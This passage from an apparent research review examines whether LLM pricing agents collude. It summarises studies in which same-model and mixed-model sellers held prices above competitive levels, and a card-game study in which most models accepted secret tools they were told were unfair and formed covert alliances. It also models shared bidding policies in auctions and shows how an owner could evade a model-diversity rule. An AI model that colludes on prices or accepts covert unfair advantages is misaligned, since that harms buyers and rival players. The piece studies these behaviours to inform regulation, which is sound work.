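| One seller uses a fixed Q-learning algorithm | 2% |
| One seller uses a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |

The theory behind the first two changes concerns separate sellers who could each break the deal. Let D be a seller's profit from undercutting once, C her profit per period from colluding, and N her profit per period from competing. Her discount factor is the weight she gives to next period's profit. If her rival always notices a price cut and then competes forever, she keeps the deal only if her discount factor is at least (D − C)/(D − N). If the rival notices only with probability ρ, the threshold rises to (D − C)/(D −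 C + ρ(C − N)). A seller is therefore more likely to cheat if she is impatient or if her rival is unlikely to notice.

These two changes left both sellers using the same model, so they give little support to the idea that a market needs different models. Changing the model's size barely lowered the price, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. The Q-learning results are better evidence for diversity. The prices set by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, kept jumping around, and the LLM seller could not establish a stable high price with it. But the Q-learning seller's unpredictability may matter more than its difference from the LLM. Keppo and colleagues also ran a smaller check with GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers priced 57% above the competitive level, compared with 36% when one was impatient and 42% when one lacked data.

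In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) varied the models. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without exchanging messages, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times and measured profit on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. When all four sellers used the same company's model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT.

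| Mixed market | Profit index | Average of the matching single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The result from the market with one of each model seems to support diversity, but GPT's presence may explain most of the drop. GPT's prices rarely settled in any market, and the three pairs that include it averaged only 0.07.

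Lee's data also show that copies of a model can coordinate on a rule that is bad for all of them. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and the sellers earned less than half the competitive profit.

Lee describes another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and others, of two firms choosing how much to produce. It compared GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found broadly similar collusion in same-model and mixed pairs.

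Using the same model does not guarantee the same policy. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that LLM sellers could sustain high prices against copies of themselves when they set a price every period and saw the full price history. When sellers received summaries of their own past profits and only occasionally updated a range of possible prices, competition between copies pushed prices down. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of instructions also had a large effect.

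None of these studies isolates a shared policy as the cause of high prices, because replacing one model with another changes both how similar the sellers are and how each tends to price. Researchers could test this better with a single private-value auction, where nobody can retaliate later, by telling the same agents in some runs that the rival is a copy and in others that it is not. If bids fell only against copies, similarity would be the likely reason. Researchers would also need to compare agents trained together with agents trained apart, because the first test would not detect a policy that shades its bids against everyone.

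The models are another limitation. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all date from the first half of 2025 and are now old. Lee ran his markets in September 2026, but with small, cheap models that did little or no reasoning. Stronger models might be better at working out what their copies will do, or more reluctant to exploit that knowledge.

### Would requiring different models help?

Theory gives a good reason to limit how much of a market one policy controls. Suppose k copies compete with m honest outsiders in a second-price auction, with n = k + m bidders in total and all values uniform between 0 and 1. A copy whose user has value v bids bv, and wins if the other copies' users have lower values and every outsider bids less than bv. When it wins, it pays (n − 1)/n × bv on average. Averaging over v, each copy earns bᵐ(1 − b(n − 1)/n)/(n + 1). Shading now sometimes makes the copies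 lose to an outsider.

| Copies among ten bidders | Best shared fraction of value to bid | Increase in each copy's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 93% | 13% |
| 9 | 56% | 178% |
| 10 | Just above 0 | Almost 900% |

One honest outsider among ten bidders removes most of the possible gain, and five remove nearly all of it. Even a fairly loose cap on market share could therefore be useful. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithms, which seems more promising than asking them to use different sizes of the same model.

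The calculation assumes that the outsiders bid honestly, but different models may not compete with each other. In Lee's experiment, adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised profits because Gemini opened high and the others settled near it. Models from different developers can also collude explicitly if they have a private channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in a card game secret tools and told them the tools were unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. When the tool was a secret strategic hint, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1 as its partner, and 97% of its offers led to a working alliance.

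An owner could also easily satisfy a rule about models without changing how its agents bid, by running ten bidders on ten different models and instructing each to bid 1% of its value. Regulators would have to compare how the agents bid, including the instructions and data each receives, which firms may not want to reveal. A posted price with enough supply avoids the problem where it is practical, because it does not matter how many buyers run the same policy.
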